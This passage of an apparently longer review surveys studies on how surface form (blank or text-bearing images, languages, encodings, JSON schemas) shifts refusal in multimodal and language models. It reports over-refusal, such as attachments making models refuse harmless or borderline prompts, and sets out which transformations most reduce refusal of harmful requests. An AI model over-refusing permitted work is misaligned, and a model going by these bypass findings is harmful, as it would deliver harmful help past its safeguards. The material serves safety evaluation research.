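| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Not reported | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

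An empty picture made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse 51 more borderline prompts out of 100, but did not change its refusal of neutral prompts. The model also stopped answering the harmful requests it had answered before. It seems to have applied a stricter threshold rather than better judgement, since it became more cautious about everything that sounded risky. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral showed no reliable change on borderline prompts, and InternVL3's seven-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

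Pixtral and LLaVA showed the opposite effect. With the blank image attached, Pixtral answered 33 more harmful requests and LLaVA answered 39 more. Adding a blank image can therefore greatly increase or decrease safety, depending on the model.

The borderline prompts in the table came from only two of the benchmark's ten categories, deception and harassment, because the source file was sorted by category. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the three affected commercial models with 30 prompts from each category. The increases were slightly larger, at 52.3 points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. There was an increase in every category on every model.

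A picture adds tokens, and a model might refuse more often simply because its input is longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues padded the typed prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B with a neutral sentence, repeated until the padding used about as many tokens as a blank picture. The model refused 54% of the borderline prompts when they had neither padding nor a picture.

| Tokens added | Refusal with text padding | Refusal with blank image |
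|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

In the last row, 33 prompts drew a refusal only with the picture and one drew a refusal only with the padding. For the exact McNemar test, that gives n = 34 flips and a smaller count of m = 1, so

p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1)] / 2³⁴ = 2 × (1 + 34) / 17,179,869,184 ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

If the picture and the padding had the same effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about four times in a billion, so length alone cannot explain the result on this model. The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B for follow-up because it showed the largest effect among five open models, and choosing a model this way can exaggerate the effect. But a blank picture produced similar increases in three separate runs, of 32, 28 and 29 points.

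A commercial host might add its own filter when a request includes an image, which could explain the change in refusal. To test this, the researchers ran the same open model, Gemma 3 12B, through a commercial host and on their own machines. Refusal rates differed by at most three points in any condition, and the blank picture raised refusal by seven points in both setups. The test is limited because Gemma's effect is small and another host could behave differently. Qwen3-VL-8B is stronger evidence that a model can show the effect by itself, since the researchers ran it with no filter. It is unknown how much the hosts contribute to the larger shifts on Claude and GPT-4o mini.

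The verdicts also came from a model, which might judge answers differently when a picture was present. With a judge model from another company, the increases on the wider set of categories were 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points, close to the original figures. In a related experiment with human labels, the original judge overcounted refusals by 3.8 points more with images than without (95% interval −8.3 to 15.9). An error of that size could not produce Claude's shift, but it could explain much of the smaller ones.

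The stricter threshold looks more like a reaction to an accidental cue than a considered policy. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models responded to attachments consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more borderline prompts with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and it refused no prompt with the white canvas that it answered with the black one, although neither colour carries information about risk. An attachment could still be a reasonable warning sign, since people may attach images more often when they ask about sensitive matters, but Zhang and colleagues could not measure how often this happens.

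### Why a blank picture is not a complete control

An image of text can make some models refuse more often, even when the text is unrelated to the request. Zhang and colleagues attached an image of a caption about a mountain landscape to unrelated borderline prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 28 more prompts with the caption than with a blank image of the same size, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 30 more. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was one point. Two other captions gave similar results on each model.

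Refusals can therefore rise from B to C simply because the picture contains something. A picture of harmless, unrelated text would be a better control, ideally with about as many words as the request and in the same font. On Claude, line drawings had about the same effect as captions, so the extra refusals do not seem to depend on reading words.

Mentioning an attachment in the typed prompt can affect refusals even when nothing is attached. With no image attached, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of borderline prompts. Adding a plain instruction to respond to the text raised this to 24%, and also adding an instruction to disregard any attached file raised it to 40%. The rate was about the same (39%) with "image" in place of "file". Attaching an actual blank image had little effect on the same model. Experiments with rendered text usually need a typed instruction about the image, so a careful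 researcher would add a matching mention to the typed-text condition.

Telling a model to ignore the picture does not reliably remove the effect. In one run, Claude refused 64% of borderline prompts with the blank picture and 52% when the system prompt described the picture as an irrelevant placeholder.

### Harmful requests written inside the picture

Li and colleagues' test set, VISAFE-EVAL, comes closer to measuring all of the first three conditions. It has 472 harmful intents, 370 from MM-SafetyBench and 102 from HarmBench, two existing collections of harmful requests. The researchers combined each intent with three kinds of typed query: the full harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral query that asked the model to list the steps of the activity in the picture.

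They combined every query with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request rendered as text in a standard, handwritten or poster style. This gave 24 combinations per intent for each of ten models. The table shows refusal rates in percent. "Rendered text" in the table means the standard style, which has black monospaced letters on a white background.

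| Model | Harmful request typed, no image | Harmful request typed, blank image | Neutral query, harmful rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
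| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 |

With the neutral query, the harmful words appeared only in the image, and the ten models still refused 61.7% to 100% of the time. Seven had refusal rates within five percentage points of their text-only rates. Gemma's rate was five points higher than with typed requests. In most of these models, refusal learned from text evidently carries over quite well to clearly rendered text.

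For the three exceptions, the size of the drop in refusals depended on whether the typed request came with a blank image. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate was 13 points lower with rendered text than with typed text alone, but 23 points lower than with typed text plus a blank image. Attaching an image made this model refuse more often, which hid part of the drop in the first comparison. GLM's drop was 17.5 points compared with typed text alone and 10 compared with typed text plus a blank image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop shrank from 12 points to 6.

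Poor reading probably explains little of GLM's remaining drop, because GLM read clean rendered text almost as well as typed text in *VISTA-Bench*.

These comparisons are inexact because the typed query changes along with the picture. The new query asks for the steps of an activity, while the original request might have asked for an opinion or a piece of writing. The new query also describes the picture as a scene, although the picture contains only words. The judge counted generic non-answers as refusals, so a model that pointed out this mismatch might have been counted as refusing. The design also includes no harmless rendered text, so it doesn't show how often models would refuse the neutral query if the picture contained the frozen Python question.

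Li and colleagues selected intents that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. This selection raises the text-only refusal rates, so the other conditions are likely to look somewhat worse by comparison. It also leaves little room for a blank image to increase refusal. Adding one raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate only from 97.0% to 98.5%, compared with a rise of about 30 percentage points on the borderline prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

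Every model refused requests shown as text in an image more often than it refused harmful scenes. With the neutral query and a harmful scene, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The difference does not prove that models are worse at recognizing harm in scenes. A scene may be less explicitly harmful than the written request because it can show the subject without showing what the person wants to do.

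### Harmless questions next to harmful text

The unrelated harmless questions measure over-refusal. The ten models refused 0.9% to 6.1% of them when no image was attached, and 10.6% to 59.9% when an image of harmful text was attached.

The presence of any picture caused some of this over-refusal. Qwen3.5-9B refused 10.6% of the harmless questions next to harmful text, 10.8% next to an ordinary photograph and 10.4% next to random noise, so the harmful words made no visible difference. Yet it always refused when the neutral query directed it to the same words. The model could apparently read them, but treated them as relevant only when the typed query referred to the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B, by contrast, refused 8.8% of the questions next to a photograph and 54.5% next to harmful text.

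In this setting, the poster style drew the fewest refusals of the three text styles in nine of the ten models. Gemma refused 32.1% of harmless questions next to standard text, 21.6% next to handwriting and 13.6% next to a poster. The model may have found posters harder to read, or it may have treated the words as part of a design rather than as a request. The reported rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

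Style had much less effect when the full harmful request was also typed. The three versions then differed by at most four points in any model, but the model could decide from the typed words alone. The style comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing layout in pixels, but it doesn't isolate layout, because a poster also changes the font and decoration. The published results give only one rendered-text rate for the neutral query, where style would have mattered most.

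### Experiments in which images reduced refusal

In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) moved the words that made each request harmful into an image, as a numbered list, and typed the rest of the request with references to the list. They tested LLaVA-1.6 (7 and 34 billion parameters) and VILA-1.5 (8 and 40 billion) on harmful prompts about cyberattacks, hate speech and medicine.

All four models refused less often with the split version. Refusals fell most for medical requests, which the models had usually refused as text. For some of the cyberattack and hate-speech prompts, the models already refused so rarely that the rate could not fall much.

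The models also understood much less. On a control set of harmless questions, they understood almost everything as text but noticeably less after the split, and the smaller VILA model did worst. Downer and colleagues counted a request as understood if the model refused it or gave a relevant response. Refusals fell even among the understood requests, so misreading does not seem to explain the whole drop. But the prompts a model understood as text were not necessarily the ones it understood after the split, so this comparison may cover different requests.

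Other factors make the size of the effect hard to judge. A separate model shortened any prompt longer than 200 characters before the split, so some requests also changed in wording and length. In a human check of 80 examples, a quarter still had important harmful words in the typed part, which probably made the split less severe than intended. The refusal detector searched for phrases and for words such as "illegal" anywhere in a response, so it could mistake an answer with a warning for a refusal. The text condition did not include a blank image.

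*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on improving safety with images, found an effect in the same direction, with better evidence about whether the models understood the requests. It compared text-only versions of 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with versions that combined text and an image. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of all image inputs that drew an off-topic answer.

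| Model | Refusal, text only | Refusal, text and image | Drop in points | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 | 16.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 | Not tested |

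### Whether the models failed to read the request

Misreading could explain some of these drops, so Zhang, Li and colleagues ran two checks. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two versions of each harmful request had the same intent, and the models said yes in 97% and 98% of cases, respectively. They also had GPT-5.4 mini sort the four open models' answers, excluding refusals, by whether they addressed the harmful intent, partly addressed it or were off topic.

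When Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not refuse, only 1.16% of its answers were off topic. The model refused about half of the image inputs, so off-topic answers made up about 0.6% of all responses. Even if it would have refused all of those requests had it read them correctly, misreading would explain only 0.6 points of the 32-point drop in refusals. The same calculation gives 2.4 of 27 points for Llama and 16 of 41 for LLaVA-1.5, so misreading may explain a substantial part of LLaVA-1.5's drop.

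If partial answers also count as misreadings, the most that misreading could contribute rises to about 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 10 for Llama, still well short of their total drops. For LLaVA-NeXT, this maximum exceeds the whole drop, because more than two-thirds of its unrefused answers were only partial. Misreading is therefore a poor explanation for the drops in the two stronger models, but a possible one for LLaVA-NeXT.

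The check has two weaknesses. A model that barely used the picture can still address the intent if the typed part revealed enough of it. Also, the shares for LLaVA-NeXT (25.00%, 68.75% and 6.25%) are exact sixteenths, which suggests that they come from far fewer answers than the model gave without refusing.

### Why the results point in different directions

Three of these studies include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their designs can be compared on the same model. The table gives its refusal rates in percent.

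| Study | Typed text in the image condition | Image | Refusal, text only | Refusal with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full borderline harmless prompt | Blank | 38 | 37 |
| Li and colleagues | Full harmful request | Blank | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Full harmful request | Harmful scene | 90.7 | 76.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Neutral query | Harmful rendered text | 90.7 | 78.8 |
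| Li and colleagues | Neutral query | Harmful scene | 90.7 | 62.1 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Version of the request that goes with an image | Image from MM-SafetyBench | 82.0 | 49.8 |

Differences in the typed text seem to explain much of the disagreement. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B still received the full harmful request in words, adding a harmful scene lowered its refusal rate by 14 points. When the typed query was neutral and only the scene was harmful, the rate fell by 29 points, close to the 32-point drop in *MMALIGNER*. Many of the intents in both experiments come from the same collection, but their selection rules and typed queries differ, so the similarity is only suggestive. *Text2VLM* also removed the most harmful words from the typed text. An experiment that leaves the request fully typed mostly tests whether a picture distracts the model, while one that moves the meaning into the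 picture tests whether the model refuses based on what it sees.

Refusal also depends on what the image shows. With the neutral query, the same model's refusal rate was 17 percentage points higher for rendered words than for a scene. Results from scenes therefore give a poor estimate for screenshots of text, which are much closer to the inputs in models' ordinary safety training.

Model generation explains some of the variation in results, but not all of it. Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of similar-sized Qwen models and found that adding a blank image raised refusal of borderline prompts from 72% to 80% in the oldest, from 37% to 38% in the middle one and from 54% to 82% in the newest. Only the last change was statistically significant. The models that became less safe with a blank image, LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral, are older and refused less to begin with. *Text2VLM* tested only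 models from roughly that period. But GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much newer, still lost more than 20 points in *MMALIGNER*, so recent training has not removed the problem in every setting.

Results from other commercial models go the opposite way. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that legibility mattered and that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to text shown as an image than to typed text. Attaching any image may make these models refuse more often, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a blank image stopped all 18 harmful answers. The models may instead be especially good at recognizing harmful words in images. Testing typed requests with a blank image attached would help tell these explanations apart.

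Without a blank-image condition, a test can overstate or understate the effect of the picture's content. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 39 more harmful requests out of 100 when Zhang and colleagues attached an empty picture, and its refusal rate fell 41 points in *MMALIGNER*. The prompts and measures differ, but attaching any image could account for much of that fall. On a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attachment would raise the refusal rate and could hide a real weakness in handling harmful text in pictures. There are no published results for GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3 Flash with a blank image on the *MMALIGNER* requests, so it is still unknown how much of their drop comes from the picture's content.

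## How layout compares with language, wording and encoding

Most of the experiments so far compare an unusual layout, or a picture, with an ordinary typed sentence. They don't include a paraphrase as a control, so they cannot rule out that any change of form, even rewording, affects whether a model refuses.

### The sceptical case

The results so far are mixed, as a sceptic would expect if refusals were unstable under any change of form. In the Zenodo preprint, JSON and YAML lowered refusal, but XML was an exception. Unfamiliar notation made most of the specialized guards in *ToolRosetta* stricter and the small chat models laxer. A blank picture made some models more cautious and others less cautious.

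Testing only requests that models refuse as plain text, as VISAFE-EVAL does, can also make ordinary instability in refusals look like a layout effect. A paper showing that a layout breaks refusal is also probably easier to publish than one showing no effect. If the sceptic is right, developers should work on making refusal more stable in general.

### 370 requests in five wordings

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, test the sceptic's premise directly, although they don't test layouts. They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and prepared each in five forms: the original English sentence, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect question. They fixed every version in advance and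 sent identical text to five models, because a model asked to do the rewording might refuse or distort the request.

Average rates of refusal and harmful answers changed little between forms of the request. Mean refusal was 82% for the original wording, 81% for the paraphrase and 75% for the Chinese translation, with the other two forms in between. Mean rates of harmful answers ranged from 8% to 13%. A lower refusal rate did not always come with more harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 13 percentage points less often in Chinese, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 14.9% to 7.8%.

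The researchers then compared each new form with the original on each model, for a total of 20 paired tests of harmful answers. After correction for multiple testing, six differences were significant, and in five of those the new form made the model safer. The only significant increase in harmful answers was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 answers became unsafe and 2 became safe (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.00001 before the correction). Random instability would hardly ever produce such an uneven split, so even this study contains one weakness specific to a model and a language.

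The other 14 tests are only weak evidence that there is no effect. In the median comparison, the outcome changed for only 26 requests, and the tests could reliably detect only splits of about 78 to 22 or more extreme.

### Counting failures in any form

Stable averages can hide large changes in which requests fail. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a model gives harmful answers to requests 1–10 in one wording and to requests 6–15 in another. The failure rate is 10% for each wording, but 15% of the requests fail in at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues calculate this second figure, called the union, over all five forms. The table gives percentages, and its last column comes from a separate run on the safe prompts in XSTest.

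| Model | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, worst single form | Harmful answers in any form (union) | Safe in original, unsafe in another | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
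| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

A union can only grow as forms are added, so some of the increase might be noise from giving the model five chances to fail. To measure that noise, the researchers sent the original wording five times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. DeepSeek-V3 worded 98% of its repeated answers differently, but the safety verdict did not change for any of the 370 requests. GPT-4o mini's verdicts did not change either. The measured noise was therefore zero (95% interval 0 to 1.0%), well below the 9.2% and 6.2% of requests that became unsafe in another form. The researchers did not measure this noise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap.

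Repeating one wording cannot reveal errors that the judge makes only with new wordings. If the judge wrongly marked 1.5% of safe answers as harmful, independently in each of the four new forms, about 6% of safe requests (1 − 0.985⁴) would appear newly unsafe. That would explain the smallest figures in the table but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The real error rate may be lower, since a human annotator agreed closely with the judge on 185 responses, including those in Chinese.

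Changes in meaning explain little of the union, which fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers excluded versions that had lost the original intent. But three of the four new forms relied on the same Chinese translation software, so a more varied set of five forms might have produced a different union.

The XSTest results fit the sceptic's account, because rewording also made models refuse harmless prompts they had answered before. They don't establish that the instability is equal in both directions, because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics. Each column also counts changes in only one direction, so neither could be negative.

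The same requests tended to fail in several of the five forms, which means that content still mattered a great deal. If failures in each form had been independent, the share of requests that failed in at least one form would have been 26% to 58%, about twice what the researchers observed.

### Does general instability explain the layout results?

The sceptic raises a serious problem for testing. If a paraphrase or translation can cause unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of requests, then a few failures with tables, or a score for the worst of several layouts, are very weak evidence about the effect of tables.

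General instability would also produce small average effects with no consistent direction, and some earlier results don't fit that pattern. Making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight open models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, by 6 to 39 points. If each model were independent and equally likely to move in either direction, all eight would move the same way in only one of 128 experiments on average. The models are not really independent, since they probably share training data and methods, but the larger drops also far exceed any change in average refusal from rewording.

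However, those drops came with added content as well as structure, and there is less evidence from better-matched comparisons. The schema experiment by Pan and colleagues changed the structure and kept most of the content, but it measured internal separation. *ToolRosetta* found almost no effect in strong models. General instability therefore seems a reasonable default explanation for scattered failures in strong models. It doesn't explain large drops in the same direction across smaller models well, though layout may not be the cause of those either.

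### When the characters change and the layout does not

An encoding rewrites the characters and can leave their arrangement alone, which is close to the reverse of a layout change. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, taught models a reversible rewriting of text and tested them on ordinary tasks and harmful requests, each in original and rewritten form. Testing only harmful requests would make a model that can't read the rewritten text look safe. Before they were taught the rewriting, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on the rewritten tasks and gave no harmful answers to the rewritten requests.

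Some models learned from examples in the prompt and others through fine-tuning. The table shows how often they gave harmful answers, in percent.

| Model | Method | Harmful share of the teaching examples | Plain requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 10% | 2.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 10% | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 10% | 13.3 | 74.3 |
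| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | None | 1.7 | 40.3 |

The models' ability declined much less than their safety. Gemini's scores on three sets of knowledge, science and mathematics questions fell by 7.3, 0 and 2.0 points. Claude also did well on two of the three.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples is weak evidence about how refusal generalizes, because it changes the model's weights and directly teaches the behavior being tested. The Gemini and Claude results are somewhat better evidence because they come from examples in a prompt, which don't change the weights. But a tenth of those examples were also harmful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the rewriting.

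The cleanest result is in the last row, where Llama was fine-tuned only on harmless examples. Its task scores in the two forms were within three points of each other, yet it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of rewritten requests and 1.7% of plain ones. Fine-tuning lowered its scores on the plain tasks by 8 to 15 points, but the low rate of harmful answers to plain requests shows that it could still refuse.

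A further test suggests that the cause is missing coverage rather than general instability. Adding refusal examples in plain text barely changed Llama's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests, from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same examples in rewritten form cut it to 8.3%. If refusal were merely unstable, the form of the examples probably wouldn't have mattered so much.

The gap also appears outside refusal. With rewritten text, Gemini more often agreed with a user's stated opinion and more often chose stereotyped answers to questions that gave no evidence either way. But the gap is not inevitable. In one run, GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of the rewritten harmful requests and mostly refused in ordinary English.

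When the team corrupted the rewritten text with extra characters, Llama's scores on the ordinary tasks fell to about 1% or less, but it still gave harmful answers to 45% of requests. A human check found that many of its answers to matched harmless requests were still relevant, so the model had kept the gist of the text even though it had lost the detail. Researchers who test whether a model can read a layout by asking only for exact answers, such as the value in one cell of a table, could therefore wrongly conclude that it had understood nothing.

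These results don't give an estimate for tables or JSON. Models can already read those formats without extra teaching, and their safety training data may include examples of them. The rewriting in the experiment was deliberately unlike ordinary text, and the models also learned to answer in it, so the experiment changed the output as well as the input.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These figures can't reliably rank encoding above images and images above wording, because the experiments can differ in the prompts they used. For GPT-4o mini, a blank picture raised the refusal rate by 34 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, while a paraphrase lowered it by 1.6 points in the study of five wordings. The picture's effect looks about twenty times as large, but the picture accompanied borderline prompts, where a small change can switch the model between answering and refusing.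 The paraphrases were of plainly harmful requests that the model refused 89% of the time.

The studies also measure failure differently. Li and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if two judges both give it at least 3 out of 5, whereas another study described below counts anything above 1. A union over five forms counts a request as a failure if the model fails on any of them, so the model has five chances to fail rather than the one it has under an ordinary rate. Even if all these differences could be corrected perfectly, the comparison would still depend on the choice of examples, since a mild paraphrase and an extreme one both count as "wording".

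The effects of two changes can be compared when the same models receive the same requests under each change and the same judge scores the responses. The best design for this is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the changes.

### Additive and interacting effects

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests written as English sentences, and that either putting the requests in a table or translating them into Spanish lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The invented figures below show two possible results when the requests are in a table and in Spanish.

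| Language | Sentence | Table, if the effects add | Table, if the effects interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Spanish | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The size of the interaction is the effect of the table in Spanish minus its effect in English:

I = [R(Spanish, table) − R(Spanish, sentence)] − [R(English, table) − R(English, sentence)]

In the additive case, I = (70 − 80) − (80 − 90) = 0. In the interacting case, I = (40 − 80) − (80 − 90) = −30 points. If the effects add, developers can test languages and layouts separately and predict the results for combinations. If they interact, a model can pass both separate tests and still do badly on a Spanish table.

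Whether a small interaction appears may depend on the scale. In English, the table cuts the odds of refusal from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, a drop of 10 percentage points. In Spanish, the same proportional cut in the odds would give a refusal rate of 64%, while the same percentage-point drop would give 70%. Either rate could reasonably count as "no interaction", but 40% would be an interaction on both scales.

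### Studies that cross language with images

Derner and Batistič (2025) report the clearest factorial results in *Beyond Words*. They gave three models the same harmful prompts in seven languages, both as typed text and as a plain line of text in an image. The table shows refusal rates for four of the languages, with typed text first and the image second.

| Model | English | Spanish | Czech | Slovenian |
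|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87 → 81 | 84 → 73 | 81 → 67 | 79 → 54 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 → 84 | 85 → 79 | 80 → 61 | 73 → 53 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 87 → 86 | 90 → 88 | 86 → 62 | 75 → 52 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the image lowered the refusal rate by 6 percentage points in English and 25 in Slovenian, an interaction of −19 points. The difference remains when measured in odds. If the image had changed the odds of refusal by the same factor in Slovenian as in English, the Slovenian refusal rate would have been about 71%, far above the 54% the researchers observed. The other two models show the same pattern, and testing Llama 4 Scout only in English would have suggested that images make it safer.

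Misread images probably explain only a small part of this. As GPT-4.1 mini's refusals in Slovenian fell by 25 percentage points, its harmful answers rose from 2% to 21%, so it evidently read many of the images correctly. The experiment did not test blank images, but this matters less than usual because if attaching an image had the same effect in every language, it would not explain the differences between them. Machine translation is a bigger concern. Derner and Batistič also did not run significance tests.

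An interaction like this does not prove that language and images affect refusal in separate ways. Refusal may be less robust in Slovenian, so that many requests are close to the point where any further change would make the model comply. Testing paraphrased requests in Slovenian would help to check this. If paraphrasing also lowered refusal by 20 points or more, the effect would not be specific to images.

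*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and human translators. It tested four models on 363 harmful scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, each with and without an image. Native speakers rated the answers, and the table shows the percentage of ratings in which they judged an answer at least mildly harmful.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
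|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

Images made little difference except for Pixtral, where they lowered the rate by about 10 points in English and 3 in Spanish. Language mattered more for GPT-5 and Pixtral, but different people rated the two languages, so part of that difference may be due to stricter English raters. Raters being stricter with all models equally could not explain why the worst model was Pixtral in English but Qwen Omni in Spanish. The study provides little evidence about rendered text, because only 89 of the 363 scenarios had the words inside the image.

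A larger benchmark, *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), found a small interaction between the language of a request and where the harm appeared. It tested eleven open models in ten languages, using one set of items with the harm mainly in the image and another with it mainly in the typed text. When the harm was mainly in the image, models gave harmful answers more often in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight languages (31.7%). When it was mainly in the text, they did so less often in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the other eight (47.9%).

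The two sets contain different items, so the gap between 34.4% and 44.1% doesn't measure the effect of using images instead of text. Only the language gaps within each set are comparable. The lower rate for harmful images in the other languages may also reflect poor understanding, since Shi and colleagues show a model misreading an image in Arabic and giving an off-topic answer that looked safe.

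These three studies test combinations of language and modality but do not vary layout. In *MLingualFC*, Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026) vary the arrangement of flowcharts across languages and find that its effect differs by model and language, although harm rates in Hindi and Punjabi are low partly because the models misread the flowcharts. There seems to be no published experiment that combines different languages with tables, forms or JSON, and none of these four studies includes a paraphrase as a control.

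## What happens inside the model

A model may answer a harmful request in an unusual layout because it fails to recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but still doesn't refuse. Improving its ability to read the layout might fix the first problem but not the second. Refusal rates don't distinguish the two, but the model's activations can help, because they may contain information missing from its answer. Researchers can also measure how a schema, a picture and a translation each change one model's activations, then check whether the changes are in the same direction. Percentages from separate experiments don't allow that comparison.

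### Noticing harm and refusing it

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to requests that became risky only when the typed text and the picture were combined. In 37% of cases, the answer ignored the part of the picture that mattered. In one example, the user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to, and the model writes an ordinary invitation. In the other 63% of cases, the model responded to the risky element but raised no safety concern.

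A model can process a detail without including it in its output, so the researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each token, in the layers most closely tied to refusal. When the harmful words were typed and the model refused, those words received 16.23% of the attention to text. When the harm was in the picture and the model failed to refuse, the harmful visual tokens received 2.98% of the attention to the image. This is consistent with the model missing the risk, but the two shares are not directly comparable. A picture can have hundreds of tokens, so a small part of it would get a small share even if attention were spread evenly.

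Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it seem to be separate steps. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites evidence that they happen in different layers, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) cites research showing that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently. The refusal direction can mix the two, because the model usually refuses most of the harmful requests that researchers use to compute it. A low score along this direction shows that the signal is weak, but not whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and failed to refuse.

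### The Schema Direction

Pan and colleagues used activations to find out how JSON tool descriptions weaken refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model each request twice, once with schema-formatted tools and once with flattened ones, and recorded the activations h at the last token before the answer. The Schema Direction is the average difference:

S = mean(h with schema) − mean(h with flattened text)

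The request and the tools are the same in both terms, so the subtraction cancels most of what the inputs share and leaves the average effect of the format. The researchers calculated S separately for harmful and harmless requests at every layer. They then compared it with the refusal direction r from ordinary chat, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(S, r) = S · r / (‖S‖ ‖r‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. For harmful requests, the cosine was negative at every layer, so schemas moved the activations away from refusal. For harmless requests, it was negative in the earlier layers and positive in the later ones.

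The contrast between harmful and harmless requests matters more than either result alone. The average gap between their scores along the refusal direction changes by

change in gap = (S for harmful − S for harmless) · r / ‖r‖

In the later layers, schemas lowered the scores of harmful requests and raised those of harmless ones, so the gap between them must have shrunk. This is consistent with the fall in AUROC, which flattening mostly reversed.

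The effect was still there when the model began to answer. At the first generated token, harmful requests scored well above harmless ones when the tools were flattened, especially in later layers. With schemas, the scores for harmful requests dropped towards those for harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the shift affects behaviour by using steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They kept the schemas in the input and subtracted the harmful Schema Direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength α. The table shows the results for harmful requests.

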